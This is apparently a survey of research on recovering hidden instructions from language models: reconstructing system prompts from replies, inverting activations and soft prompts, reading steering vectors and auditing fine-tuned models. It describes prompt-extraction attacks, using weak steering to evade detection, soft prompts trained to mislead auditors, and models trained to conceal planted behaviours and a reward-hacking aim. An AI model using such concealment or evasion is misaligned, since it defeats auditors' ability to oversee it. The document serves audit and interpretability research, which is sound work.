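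Before training, the models detected between 0% and 8.1% of vectors for 121 new concepts. After training, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 detected the most, 95.5%, and named the right concept in 71.2% of trials. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 detected 90.8% but named the right concept more often, in 78.2% of trials. The smaller Llama 3 detected only 43.3% and named the right concept in 29.1% of trials. No model reported an injection when there was none.

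Detection depends on how far the vector moves the activations compared with their ordinary variation:

signal-to-noise ratio = α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

Σ describes how much activations vary from one prompt to another. If v has length 3 and points in a direction where the normal standard deviation is 2, the ratio is 1.5 at α = 1 and 3 at α = 2. In the Gemma model, the detection rate was close to zero when α was below 1 and above 90% by α = 2, so an operator might avoid detection by using a small α.

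The trained detectors also worked mainly on vectors that pointed in roughly the same direction as the training ones. They detected vectors with a cosine above 0.6 at least 64% of the time, whatever method had produced them, but the rate was 9% or less for vectors with a cosine below 0.3. A vector trained to reproduce a whole system prompt could easily have a cosine that low, and it wouldn't correspond to a single nameable concept.

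None of this helps an ordinary customer much. Someone with black-box access can't train the model, and an operator who wants secrecy has no reason to, so the detection rates before training are the ones that apply to customers. A model provider or a regulator could use such training to make steering visible, but it lowered Gemma's accuracy on school mathematics from 82.8% to 13.0%. Running the adapter at 90% strength raised accuracy to 33.2% without reducing detection. Although trained to detect steering, the models were easier to steer than the originals.

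### Reconstructing a prompt from ordinary replies

An attacker can also infer the instruction from the model's behavior in normal use, without relying on what the model knows about itself. Such attacks need no suspicious query, so a filter on the model's inputs won't stop them, and neither will a decoy that appears only when someone asks for the instructions.

*PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) describes several of these methods. One of the best known, output2prompt from 2024, trains a pretrained text-to-text model on about 30,000 prompts and their replies to reconstruct prompts from replies. It needs around 64 replies for each hidden prompt and mostly recovers the meaning, seldom the exact words. Reverse prompt engineering, from 2025, needs no training. It asks the target model to guess the prompt behind its own replies, then searches for better guesses. Other methods use the probabilities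 the model assigns to possible next tokens. These probabilities carry a lot of information about the preceding text, but many services don't show them.

PTP itself, short for previous-token prediction, works from a single reply. It trains a second model to predict each token from the ones that follow it:

P( yₜ₋₁ | yₜ, yₜ₊₁, … )

To get training data, the attacker prompts the target model with each token in its vocabulary and lets it continue for 64 to 256 tokens. The attacker reverses each sequence and trains a new model from scratch on the reversed text, with the usual next-token objective. A short second stage trains it on real prompts joined to their replies, also reversed. Given a new reply written backwards, the model produces the prompt backwards. Suhail and colleagues report more accurate reconstruction than earlier methods, and an inverse model trained on one language model's output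 also worked on replies from GPT-4o.

They count a reconstruction as successful if it makes the target produce a similar reply, even when it differs from the original prompt. By that standard, an attack can succeed even if no written prompt ever existed. The argument still applies to soft prompts, although researchers developed these methods for text, and PTP treats the prompt as a single piece, whereas a customer faces a hidden instruction combined with a known question. A soft prompt is trained to match the replies of its source prompt, so a method that uses only replies should recover much the same text from either, especially when the match is close.

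Watching can reveal only instructions that affect the observed replies, though, so a rule against giving legal advice stays hidden until someone asks for legal advice. Even when an instruction does affect the replies, it can be hard to infer precisely, as GPT-4's imprecise guesses in Melamed and colleagues' experiment suggest.

### Recovering a steering vector from lists of numbers

*Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) found that replies can identify a steering vector even when they seem unrelated to it. Morgulis and Hewitt trained vectors to make a model produce a target, either an animal's name or a statement such as "AI is superior to humans". With the vector active, they asked the model for lists of random three-digit numbers and discarded any reply that contained anything else.

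They then took a clean copy of the same model, froze its weights, and trained one new vector v to make those number lists more probable:

h ← h + α · g · v / ‖v‖

loss = −average of log P(numbers | request, v)

The factor g is close to 1 within a range of layers and close to 0 outside it. Training fits the range, the strength α and the vector together, using 10,000 lists. On all four models tested, the recovered vector pointed in much the same direction as the original, while vectors trained on lists from an unsteered model did not.

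To interpret a recovered vector, Morgulis and Hewitt added it to the model at increasing strengths and asked neutral questions such as "Who are you?". At the right strength, one model repeatedly gave the planted statement that Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple. GPT-4o described the bias from all the answers without being told what it was. Its descriptions were generally accurate, though recovery was weaker for statements than for animals.

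The attacker needs the underlying model's weights but only black-box access to the steered service, which is realistic for services built on open models. The method also assumes that the operator adds one fixed vector across a continuous range of layers. In early tests it failed when the bias came from a written system prompt, so a steering vector may be easier to trace than text. A vector that acts on every token shifts all the model's output in a consistent way, whereas an instruction to love owls is unlikely to affect a list of numbers so uniformly. But Morgulis and Hewitt used the strongest steering that still produced valid lists, and a weaker vector would probably shift the output less.

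### Copying the behaviour without the wording

Many competitors want the wording only so they can reproduce the product's behaviour, which no defence can hide because users have to see it. In ProxyPrompt's threat model, Zhuang and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that the attacker has neither the kind of queries the prompt is for nor the replies it should produce, although a paying customer has both.

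A customer can also use the operator's techniques to copy a chatbot. Pape and colleagues' LoRA adapters, which matched their soft prompts, were trained only on 640 questions and the replies to them. A rival who collected as many replies from a chatbot prompted to talk like a pirate could train a similar adapter without seeing the chatbot's instructions. In that experiment, the adapter and the source prompt ran on the same model, so copying a service built on a different model might work less well.

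Secrecy helps most with content that rarely or never appears in replies. In the study of real applications, 4.7% of leaked prompts contained private documents or similar knowledge, and 1.6% contained access details such as passwords for outside services. One popular travel planner's prompt contained the key to a mapping service. A single successful extraction revealed the key, which would not have been revealed by watching the planner suggest routes. Replacing such a prompt with vectors would remove the text, but if the model itself must write the key into each map request, the vectors must still let it produce every character correctly.

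## Can soft prompts, steering vectors and activations be turned back into text?

Someone with white-box access can try to recover text directly from the vectors, without questioning the model or studying its replies. Their chances depend mostly on where the vectors came from. If a model computed the activations from a written prompt, there is an exact text to recover, and recent methods often succeed. A soft prompt or steering vector may not correspond to any text, in which case an investigator can at best describe it accurately.

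Services often store or send the activations computed from a text instead of the text itself. A prompt cache stores a system prompt this way, and some services split a model's layers across computers with different owners, which pass activations to one another. An operator might hope that whoever handles these activations can't read the prompt from them.

### Different prompts give different activations

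Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that, with probability one, two different prompts produce different activations at the last token. This holds even though several of a model's operations lose information. Normalisation, for instance, rescales each vector to a standard size, so a vector and its double come out almost identical. But written prompts are a tiny selection of all the inputs a model could process, and an operation that merges some vectors need not merge any two prompts.

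The proof treats the model's weights θ as variables. For two prompts s and s′, let r be the activation at the last token, and take the squared distance between the two activations:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

A standard model consists of operations such as multiplication and exponentials, so h is real-analytic, an especially smooth kind of function. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, much as a curve drawn on a page has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues show that h isn't zero everywhere by constructing weights that separate the two prompts, for example by making an attention head focus on the first token where the prompts differ. Developers start training from random weights, so the chance of starting where two prompts collide is zero. A step of gradient descent can't flatten a region of possible weights into a set with no volume, so training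 almost surely doesn't create collisions either.

A developer could still create a collision on purpose by giving two tokens the same embedding. Rounding the weights to a few bits, a common way to save memory, also falls outside the proof. The researchers therefore searched for collisions in real models by comparing 100,000 prompts with one another, about five billion pairs, and found none. In the last layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the two closest prompts were 0.62 apart, well above the collision threshold of 0.000001. Rounding to 4 or 8 bits increased the smallest distance in all three models where they tried both.

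### Recovering a prompt one token at a time

The theorem guarantees that only one prompt fits, and Nikolaou and colleagues introduced an algorithm called SipIt to find it. SipIt needs the model's weights and the activations at every position in one layer. It works because the activation at each position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it.

Suppose an attacker has the activations for "Reply with a pirate accent". The attacker runs each vocabulary item through a copy of the model as the first token and compares the result with the first stolen activation. Only "Reply" matches, so it is the first token. Next, the attacker tries "Reply" followed by each vocabulary item, compares the results with the second activation, and finds that "with" matches. The attacker repeats this for each remaining position.

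Fixing each token before moving on makes the search feasible. With 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000 items, SipIt needs at most

20 × 128,000 = 2,560,000 checks

whereas trying every possible 20-token prompt would take 128,000²⁰, or about 10¹⁰², checks. Even 2.56 million is far more than SipIt normally needs, because it uses gradients to try the likeliest tokens first. On Llama 3.1 it tried an average of 0.21% of the vocabulary at each position, or about 270 items. At that rate, a 20-token prompt takes roughly 5,400 checks.

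The main test used GPT-2 Small and 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, ten of which were random strings. SipIt recovered every prompt in full, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying the vocabulary in random order also worked but took more than an hour per prompt.

SipIt can recover a prompt even if the activations aren't exact. It still finds the right token if the error at each position is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates, because the true token's activation is then still the nearest. SipIt also recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts from versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B with weights rounded to 4 bits. Storing a text prompt only as activations therefore does little to keep it secret from anyone who has those activations and the model.

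### Longer prompts and less information

Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, tested prompts of up to 4,112 tokens. They used a search that adjusts the whole prompt at once, and trained a separate model, an inverter, to translate activations into text. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied a search that works one position at a time, like SipIt, but chooses each token only when the search at that position ends. Zhao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Rep2Text*, tried to recover a text from the activation of its last token alone.

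The table shows what each method needs. The methods that don't need the weights still require more than black-box access, because the attacker must see activations and collect many of them paired with known texts. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of recovered tokens that are correct with the share of original tokens recovered.

| Method | Activations | Weights | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
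| SipIt | Every position | Yes | 20 tokens, GPT-2 | All tokens correct |
| One-position search | Every position | Yes | 10 tokens, GPT-2 | 66.9% to 97.5% of prompts exact |
| Whole-prompt search | Every position | Yes | Longest prompts in four datasets, Llama 3 | Average F1 of 92 to 98 |
| Trained inverter | Every position | No | About 26 tokens, Llama 3.1 | F1 of 97, 61% of prompts exact |
| Last-token decoder | Last position only | No | 16 tokens, four models | About half the words |

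The whole-prompt search starts with a blank vector at every position. It runs these vectors through the model's early layers and uses gradient descent to reduce the distance between the resulting activations and the stolen ones. Finally, it replaces each vector with the token whose embedding is most similar. In deep layers the gradients become very large, so the researchers restrict each vector to a bounded mixture of about 4,000 basic directions. With this limit, they recovered the 4,112-token medical consultation prompt from the middle layer of Llama 3 with an F1 of 87.

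The attack recovered none of the long Llama prompts perfectly. Its errors were often close in meaning, such as "boyfriend" for "friend", because the words have similar embeddings. With a version of Qwen2.5 specialised for code, it recovered between 40% and 64% of long programming prompts exactly. The attack could therefore recover system prompts with thousands of tokens.

The one-position search was slower and less accurate than SipIt. Słowikowski and Majewski found that most of its errors involved very common words such as "the", "and" and "of", whose embeddings are close together. Names, technical terms and digits were almost always correct. They suggest that random strings such as passwords may be easier to recover than ordinary prose, which is a risk for operators who put access keys in their prompts. Unlike someone who gets a prompt by questioning a chatbot, an attacker with stolen activations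 can check the result by running the recovered tokens through the model, since a wrong token produces clearly different activations.

Recovery from a single activation is much less precise. Zhao and colleagues trained a small network on 640,000 text sequences to convert the activation into several input vectors for a second language model, which then writes the text. Word overlap with the original fell from about 0.60 for 8-token texts to 0.36 for 64 tokens and 0.30 for 256, although the recovered text was usually on the same topic. In one example, a sentence about 18 films submitted to the 37th Academy Awards became one about 14 films submitted to the 80th. A refund policy recovered this way might still be about refunds but give the wrong number of days. Better methods may recover more, since the theorem implies that the last activation almost surely identifies the whole prompt.

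Dong, Meng and colleagues added random noise to the activations as a defence. Even the weakest noise they tried stopped their whole-prompt search, but the trained inverter was much harder to stop. Rounding Llama 3's weights to 4 bits hardly affected the inverter. When they added noise to the model's input embeddings instead, the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell below 40% before the inverter's recovery got noticeably worse. Noise strong enough to defeat the inverter reduced the model's accuracy to chance.

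### Why soft prompts are different

All these methods assume that the activations came from a real text. SipIt will probably fail at the first position if an attacker runs it on a soft prompt's activations, because none of the 128,000 vocabulary items produces a matching activation. Nearly all soft prompts match no text exactly, because the 40,960 numbers in a ten-vector soft prompt for Llama can vary continuously, while there are only finitely many ten-token texts. Zhuang and colleagues count the information lost in converting vectors to tokens as part of ProxyPrompt's protection.

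An investigator can still look for the nearest text, usually with nearest-token projection. This method takes the dot product of each vector in the soft prompt with every token's embedding and picks the token with the highest result. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with "pirate" at (4, 1) and "soup" at (1, 4). The soft vector (2, 3) scores 11 for "pirate" and 14 for "soup", so it projects to "soup". Every other vector whose second number is larger than its first also projects to "soup", even if it affects the model differently.

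Pape and colleagues tested two attacks by someone who has both the model's weights and the soft prompt itself. One was generally unsuccessful, and the other recovered individual words but no meaningful text. They consider the second attack mostly impractical because it requires so much access. A customer wouldn't have that access, but an auditor or a thief who copies the operator's files could. One recovered word may also be enough to convey the gist of a short instruction, such as "pirate" from "Reply with a pirate accent".

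The instruction may also still be in the vectors when no text can be found there. Dong, Jia and colleagues showed that a single vector can hold enough information for a suitably trained model to write out a long source prompt. An investigator could also ignore the vectors' positions and search for text that has the same effect on the model. When Pape and colleagues tried to hide prompts in scrambled text, their search for strings with the right effect kept finding words such as "pirate" and "robotic". The same search should find similar words when its targets are replies produced with a soft prompt, since those replies are nearly the same as the ones produced with a text prompt.

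### Vectors that project to the wrong text

Even if projection gives a readable sentence, the sentence may be misleading. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, trained soft prompts to perform one task while projecting to a text about something else. They added a second term to the usual training loss:

loss = task loss + γ · ‖p − e‖² / L

Here p is the soft prompt, e contains the embeddings of the chosen text, L is the number of tokens, and γ sets how strongly training pulls the vectors towards that text. With γ at 0.01, the vectors stayed close enough to the text that projecting them recovered nearly all of it, but they could still change enough to learn the task.

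The experiments used a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters and five classification tasks, including judging film reviews and sorting news by topic. The 62 target texts were 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences. The table shows averages over all the texts. Overlap is the F1 score between the words that the soft prompt projects to and the words of the target text.

| Task | Accuracy, ordinary soft prompt | Accuracy, misleading soft prompt | Overlap with target text |
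|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1 |
| Film reviews, five classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2 |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4 |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9 |
| Type of question | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1 |

On most tasks, a misleading soft prompt performed within about 2% of an ordinary one. One prompt that classified news with 89.2% accuracy projected word for word to an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another classified film reviews but projected to a line of code. Soft prompts trained to project to a correct description of their own task did no better than those trained to project to irrelevant text.

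Khashabi and colleagues call this mismatch waywardness. They explain that every token has a region of vectors that project to it, as "soup" did in the two-number example, and that the model's many layers can turn small differences within a region into very different behaviour. This fits their finding that waywardness was stronger in larger models, where the accuracy loss on film reviews fell from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest. Very short prompts gave training less freedom, and with only four vectors the projected words overlapped with the target text by less than 60%.

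These experiments show that people can train soft prompts to be misleading, which is a concern if an operator wants to deceive an auditor. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applicants. The prompt projects to a fair-sounding description but makes the model discriminate against a minority group. A customer who reads the description and tries a few examples might not notice. Unlike ProxyPrompt's decoy, which fools people who ask the model for its instructions, this kind would fool people who inspect the vectors.

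### Having the model describe a soft prompt

Projection considers each vector separately and ignores what the model does with it. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, used the model's own processing instead. Their method, InSPEcT, has three steps:

1. Run the soft prompt through the model and save the activations at each of its positions in a chosen layer.
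2. Give the model a second, written prompt that contains several descriptions of other tasks, each with its list of possible answers, followed by a row of meaningless placeholder tokens.
3. Replace the placeholders' activations with the saved ones and let the model continue the text.

If the model has processed the soft prompt as a task description, it should follow the pattern of the examples and describe the task in words. Patchscopes is the technique of moving activations into another prompt to get a description of them.

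Ramati and colleagues trained soft prompts of 7 to 56 vectors for classification tasks on Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. InSPEcT turned a soft prompt for judging film reviews into "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". It turned one for sorting news into a list of topics that included the four correct categories but also politics, which wasn't one of them. The best descriptions named every possible answer and scored 0.8 to 0.9 for word overlap with a reference description.

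Ramati and colleagues applied InSPEcT to versions of each soft prompt saved during training, and the descriptions became more accurate as the soft prompt got better at its task. This is evidence that the model uses the vectors and doesn't just guess a plausible task from the examples in the written prompt, which all describe classification tasks. Those examples were no more helpful for a good soft prompt than for a bad one, so the improvement must have come from the vectors. Longer soft prompts also gave better descriptions.

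InSPEcT could even reveal features that the developers hadn't intended a soft prompt to learn. Ramati and colleagues trained soft prompts on SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Some words in the dataset are misleadingly associated with certain answers. When asked which features the soft prompt used, the model mentioned such words more often as training went on. With soft prompts whose descriptions contained one of these words, the model also tended to give the associated answer too often.

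InSPEcT is a better way to read a soft prompt than projection, but it can't guarantee that an operator hasn't disguised the prompt. The experiments covered only classification, where one line can describe nearly the whole task, and some descriptions were unclear. Ramati and colleagues also trained their soft prompts in the ordinary way. An operator who knew about InSPEcT might add a term to the training loss that makes it produce a false description, much as Khashabi and colleagues did for projection. Using InSPEcT to find one exception in a long list of rules is a separate, harder problem.

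### Reading a steering vector

A steering vector made by subtracting averages comes from many texts, so there is no single original text to recover. An investigator can still look for the words or concepts it promotes. The quickest way is vocabulary projection, also known as the logit lens. A model scores each possible next token by multiplying its final activation by that token's output vector, and the investigator can use the steering vector in place of the activation. If the output vectors are (2, 1) for "Arr", (0, 1) for "The" and (−1, 1) for "Indeed", the pirate vector (3, 1) from the earlier example gives them scores of 7, 1 and −2, so "Arr" ranks first.

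Projection works best for vectors that act near the end of the model, but most steering happens in the middle layers, and the later layers may transform the vector before it affects any word. A list of words also gives little information about how they fit together. For example, the list for a vector that replaces a whole system prompt might include "refund", "sale" and "days" without showing what the refund policy is. As with soft prompts, very different vectors can have the same few words at the top of their lists.

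A steering vector can also be broken down into the directions, or features, of a sparse autoencoder, many of which researchers have labelled with a meaning. The pirate vector might be mostly a feature for nautical slang plus a smaller one for exclamations. But autoencoders learn from ordinary activations, and a steering vector is a difference between activations, which can look quite unlike them. The strength of a feature also usually can't be negative, so the autoencoder can't directly represent a push away from formality.

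A third option is a verbalizer, a language model that receives an activation and describes it in sentences. InSPEcT is one example. Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained similar detectors to name injected concepts, but these worked poorly on vectors that pointed in unfamiliar directions. An investigator who has the vector can also add it at increasing strengths and ask neutral questions, as Morgulis and Hewitt did. This has the advantage of testing what the vector does in the layers where it acts.

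Vectors made directly from one prompt's activations may reveal more. Ardoin and colleagues, for instance, build a vector as a weighted sum of an instruction's activations. A decoder like the one in *Rep2Text*, which recovers about half the words from a single activation, might recover part of the instruction's wording, although summing several activations could make this harder.

### Do verbalizers read the activation or guess?

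Because a verbalizer is a language model, it can produce a convincing answer from its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods for this problem: Patchscopes, which needs no training when the verbalizer is the same model that produced the activations, and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), which trains a model to answer questions about activations inserted into it.

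The first test came from earlier work. In it, a verbalizer answers factual questions about something mentioned in the target model's input, such as a country's currency. The control was a model that received the same question and the original text, but no activations. With Llama 3.1, LIT and the control both averaged 64%, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. A good score on this test therefore doesn't show that a verbalizer has extracted anything beyond the input text. In a further test, reconstructing the input from the activations and answering from that reconstruction matched LIT on most question types.

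In one experiment, the researchers made up people's names and attributes, such as their home countries and favourite foods, trained a target model on biographies of these people, and confirmed that it had learned the facts. Both verbalizers, which had never seen the biographies, then answered questions about the people from the target's activations and scored zero on all six attributes. In another version, the countries and foods were real but shuffled so that they no longer matched what the names suggested. There, a verbalizer gave the stereotypical answers more often than the ones the target had learned.

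They also ran the reverse test, training the verbalizer on facts the target had never learned. A faithful verbalizer should have scored zero, but accuracy ranged from 12% to 50%. Luck may explain some of this, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, and Patchscopes produces one output per layer and is marked correct if any of them contains the answer. Still, the overall pattern suggests that verbalizers often draw on their own training rather than the target's activations.

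The criticism matters less when the goal is to recover a written system prompt from activations, because a verbalizer that reports only the input is then reporting what is wanted. With a soft prompt or steering vector, there is no hidden text for the verbalizer to repeat, so an accurate description is better evidence that the information came from the vector. In either case, the verbalizer can still fill gaps with likely guesses. If it reports that a shop's assistant gives refunds within 30 days, the number may have come from the activations or vector, or it may just be a common refund period.

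An investigator can test for guessing by repeating the procedure with random or untrained vectors. If the 30-day rule still appears, it didn't come from the operator's vector. The investigator can also use the description as an ordinary prompt and compare the model's replies with those it gives under the hidden instruction. This comparison would catch a wrong number of days only if the test questions included purchases near the limit.

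Newer methods try to make the descriptions more reliable. Zhao and colleagues cite one from 2026 that first trains a model to reconstruct the source text from an activation, then trains it on preferences between descriptions to reduce invented details. Another, SAEExplainer, trains a model to describe sparse features, using activation scores as the reward. Accuracy also depends on which model the verbalizer is built from. When Li and colleagues trained Mistral's Ministral model to read Llama's activations, its accuracy on the six types of factual question was at most 20%, compared with 41% to 84% when Llama read its own. For now, an investigator probably needs a verbalizer built from the same model that the operator uses.

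## Can an investigator recover instructions from the weights?

When an operator trains an instruction into a model's weights, there is no separate prompt or vector to inspect. An investigator has only the fine-tuned model, and perhaps the original, and has to work out what the training taught. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a question-answering task. Given a model and a fine-tuned version of it, the task is to correctly answer a question, in words, about how the two differ. For the pirate bot, the question might be "What were you trained to do?"

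Researchers plant a behaviour in a model and test whether a method finds it, so they can score the method's answers. The four main approaches require different kinds of access.

| Approach | What the investigator examines | Is the original model needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning and sampling | Replies, sometimes with control over how they begin | No |
| Activation differencing | Both models' activations on the same text | Yes |
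| Weight-change description | The fine-tuned model's answers with an extra adapter attached | Yes, to train the adapter |
| Activation oracle | Activations, which another model describes | Yes, to train the oracle |

A customer can use only questioning and sampling, and not every form of it. An auditor with the operator's files could use all four.

### Reading the adapter's numbers

If the operator trained a LoRA adapter, an investigator could also look at its numbers without running any model. One obstacle is that the same adapter can take infinitely many forms. It adds the product BA to a weight matrix, and for any invertible matrix R,

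BA = (BR)(R⁻¹A)

Doubling every number in B and halving every number in A, for example, doesn't change the model's behaviour. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) convert each adapter to a standard form. A network can then use this form to classify the adapter's attributes and predict how well it performs. But classification requires a list of known categories, which an investigator looking for an unknown instruction doesn't have.

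*From LoRA to Language* (2026) tried to read words out of adapters trained on ALFWorld, the simulated household game. It took the main directions of each adapter's update and scored every token against them, much as vocabulary projection does for a steering vector. Most of the game's command words ranked first for some direction in some layer, but this happened for every adapter. With so many layers and directions to search, finding a word is weak evidence about any particular adapter.

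The same experiments did locate a rule within an adapter. The full adapter won 90% of its games and followed a trained rule 90% of the time. When only its changes to the attention matrices were kept, it still won 77% of games but followed the rule 7% of the time. When only its changes to the operation that processes each position separately were kept, it won 92% of games and followed the rule 92% of the time. An investigator could learn where the rule is stored by making this comparison, but not what the rule is.

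### Questioning and sampling

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in a reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors discovered the aim. That exercise used only one model, and human auditors can't repeat the search once they know the answer, so later studies mostly use language models as auditors.

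In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One gives hints about a secret word. Another tailors its advice to the user's gender, which it learned in training. The third follows an instruction given in the prompt in Base64, a simple text encoding, so its weights contain only the tendency to obey and conceal the instruction.

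The most effective technique was prefilling, in which the investigator writes the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues it. In a related technique, the model writes the user's next message. This can work because training to keep a secret applies mainly to the assistant's side of the conversation. Both techniques require more access than an ordinary chat window provides.

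These techniques let a smaller auditor model find the gender and the encoded instruction more than 90% of the time. The task was fairly easy, because the auditor knew what kind of secret to look for, had only two genders to choose from, and got five guesses at the instruction. Prefilling mostly failed on the secret word, although asking for it in another language helped. Vocabulary projection and sparse autoencoders worked better than reading the replies alone, but not as well as prefilling. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, in which case the activations may not contain it.

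AuditBench is a larger test, with 56 versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Each was given one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and was then trained not to admit it. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigates each model and succeeds if any of its ten guesses is right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which uses a helper model to write many plain-text openings that the target continues outside the chat format.

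The result depended heavily on how the models learned the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues trained half the models on 40,000 documents that describe the behaviour, and half on conversations that demonstrate it. The text-completion tool found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on the document-trained models. On conversation-trained models with the stronger training against disclosure, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and the average success rate was 22.2%.

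Context distillation resembles the conversation-trained case because the student model learns only from replies. An operator who also trains on the policy text, as Wang and colleagues did for their tool policy, is closer to the document-trained case, and the resulting model is probably easier to investigate. The lowest success rates are for models deliberately trained to resist questioning. Before that training, questioning the AuditBench models often readily revealed their behaviours.

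### Comparing activations before and after training

An investigator who has both models can run them on the same text and subtract. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this with 10,000 pieces of random web text, using the first five tokens and the middle layer. For each position j, they computed

δⱼ = average over texts of (hⱼ in the fine-tuned model − hⱼ in the original)

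An investigator can subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's activations on the same text. Steering vectors come from a similar subtraction, but between one model's activations under two conditions. If fine-tuning shifts the activation by (1, 2) whatever the text, the text's contribution cancels and (1, 2) remains.

They then used Patchscopes to convert δ into words, and also added δ to the fine-tuned model as a steering vector, at high strength, to see what the model wrote. One test model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers. When they steered this model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began writing about "cozy cat coffee".

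The study covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An agent based on GPT-5, given these readings and five questions to ask, identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of them. Without the readings, the best agent did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. Identifying the details was much harder. The agent's answers scored at least 4 out of 5 for only 30% of models, compared with 1% for questioning alone. For a model trained on false baking advice, naming the subject scored a 2, and higher grades required specific claims, such as the wrong oven temperature.

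An investigator may not need the exact original model for comparison. On models trained on false facts, the agent did about as well when the comparison model was an earlier version that had not yet been trained to chat.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, a model can lower its loss by always favouring baking. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along δ with the original model's. All three models became worse at predicting their training data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

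A pirate accent should leave a strong trace of this kind, since every training reply has it. But the trace is easy to weaken. When the researchers mixed the training documents with an equal number of ordinary texts, no agent averaged above 2, though some models learned the planted facts less well. Broad training of the kind that turns a raw model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

Internal differences may not always be the best ones to study. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that a language model describing differences in behaviour did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, and its descriptions were usually more abstract.

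### Training a model to describe its own changes

Goel and colleagues start by fine-tuning thousands of copies of one original model, each with a behaviour they know. They then train one more LoRA adapter, A, to make every copy answer a question about its own training:

loss = average over i of −log P(yᵢ | qᵢ, Mᵢ + A)

Mᵢ is a fine-tuned copy, qᵢ is the question and yᵢ is the correct answer. Only A changes. An investigator can then attach A to a new fine-tuned version of the same original model and ask it the question.

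In the main test, each copy brought up one topic, such as professional basketball, but only if the user's message began with a secret code. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on 100 others. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, answers produced using the adapter scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic. Asking the model directly scored 1.21, and guessing from its replies to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. Questioning worked about as well as the adapter only when the questions included the secret code, which an investigator wouldn't know.

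Goel and colleagues also trained an adapter to report the code itself, which contains three digits that vary from model to model. It failed on all 100 test copies of each of five models. They suggest that a model can name a behaviour by starting to produce it, whereas naming the code would require reversing the mechanism that recognises it. The method also didn't transfer between kinds of training. An adapter trained to name topics scored 1.25 at summarising news that a model had learned.

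In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) got much broader transfer with larger models and more varied training behaviours, including role-play, odd habits and rules that apply only to certain requests. They added a stage that trains the adapter to prefer accurate descriptions to invented ones. On AuditBench, an agent with this adapter succeeded in 59% of runs. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for text completion, so the adapter's lead may be negligible.

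Another of their results is more relevant to hidden prompts. To make most of their training models, they gave a model a system prompt, collected its replies, and fine-tuned on those replies without the prompt, which is essentially context distillation. On new models from the same categories, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 correctly described the planted behaviour 77.3% of the time with the adapter and less than 10% of the time without it. An investigator who prepares for the right kind of instruction therefore has a good chance of recovering what a one-sentence source prompt asked for.

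### Asking an activation oracle

An activation oracle is a verbalizer trained to answer a wide range of questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give it a prompt that contains placeholder tokens and a question. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds a recorded activation vᵢ to the activation hᵢ at each placeholder:

h′ᵢ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ · vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖

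The scaling gives the added vector the same length as hᵢ. If hᵢ has length 10 and vᵢ has length 200, the software shrinks vᵢ to length 10 before adding it.

The oracle's training set had about a million examples. Some were questions about a system prompt that assigns a personality, such as a pirate's. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, or tasks where the oracle had to predict the words before or after the recorded activations. All the activations came from the original model, so the oracle received none from a fine-tuned model until the audit.

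On the secret-word models, the oracle found the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On the encoded instruction it scored 59% against 52%, well below what Cywiński and colleagues achieved with prefilling. Karvonen and colleagues also tested six models trained on a mix of half ordinary chat and half bad medical advice, risky investments or dangerous sports. Given the activation differences, the oracle averaged about 2 out of 5, the same as Minder and colleagues' method. A score of 2 means it identified the subject of the training but not that the advice was bad.

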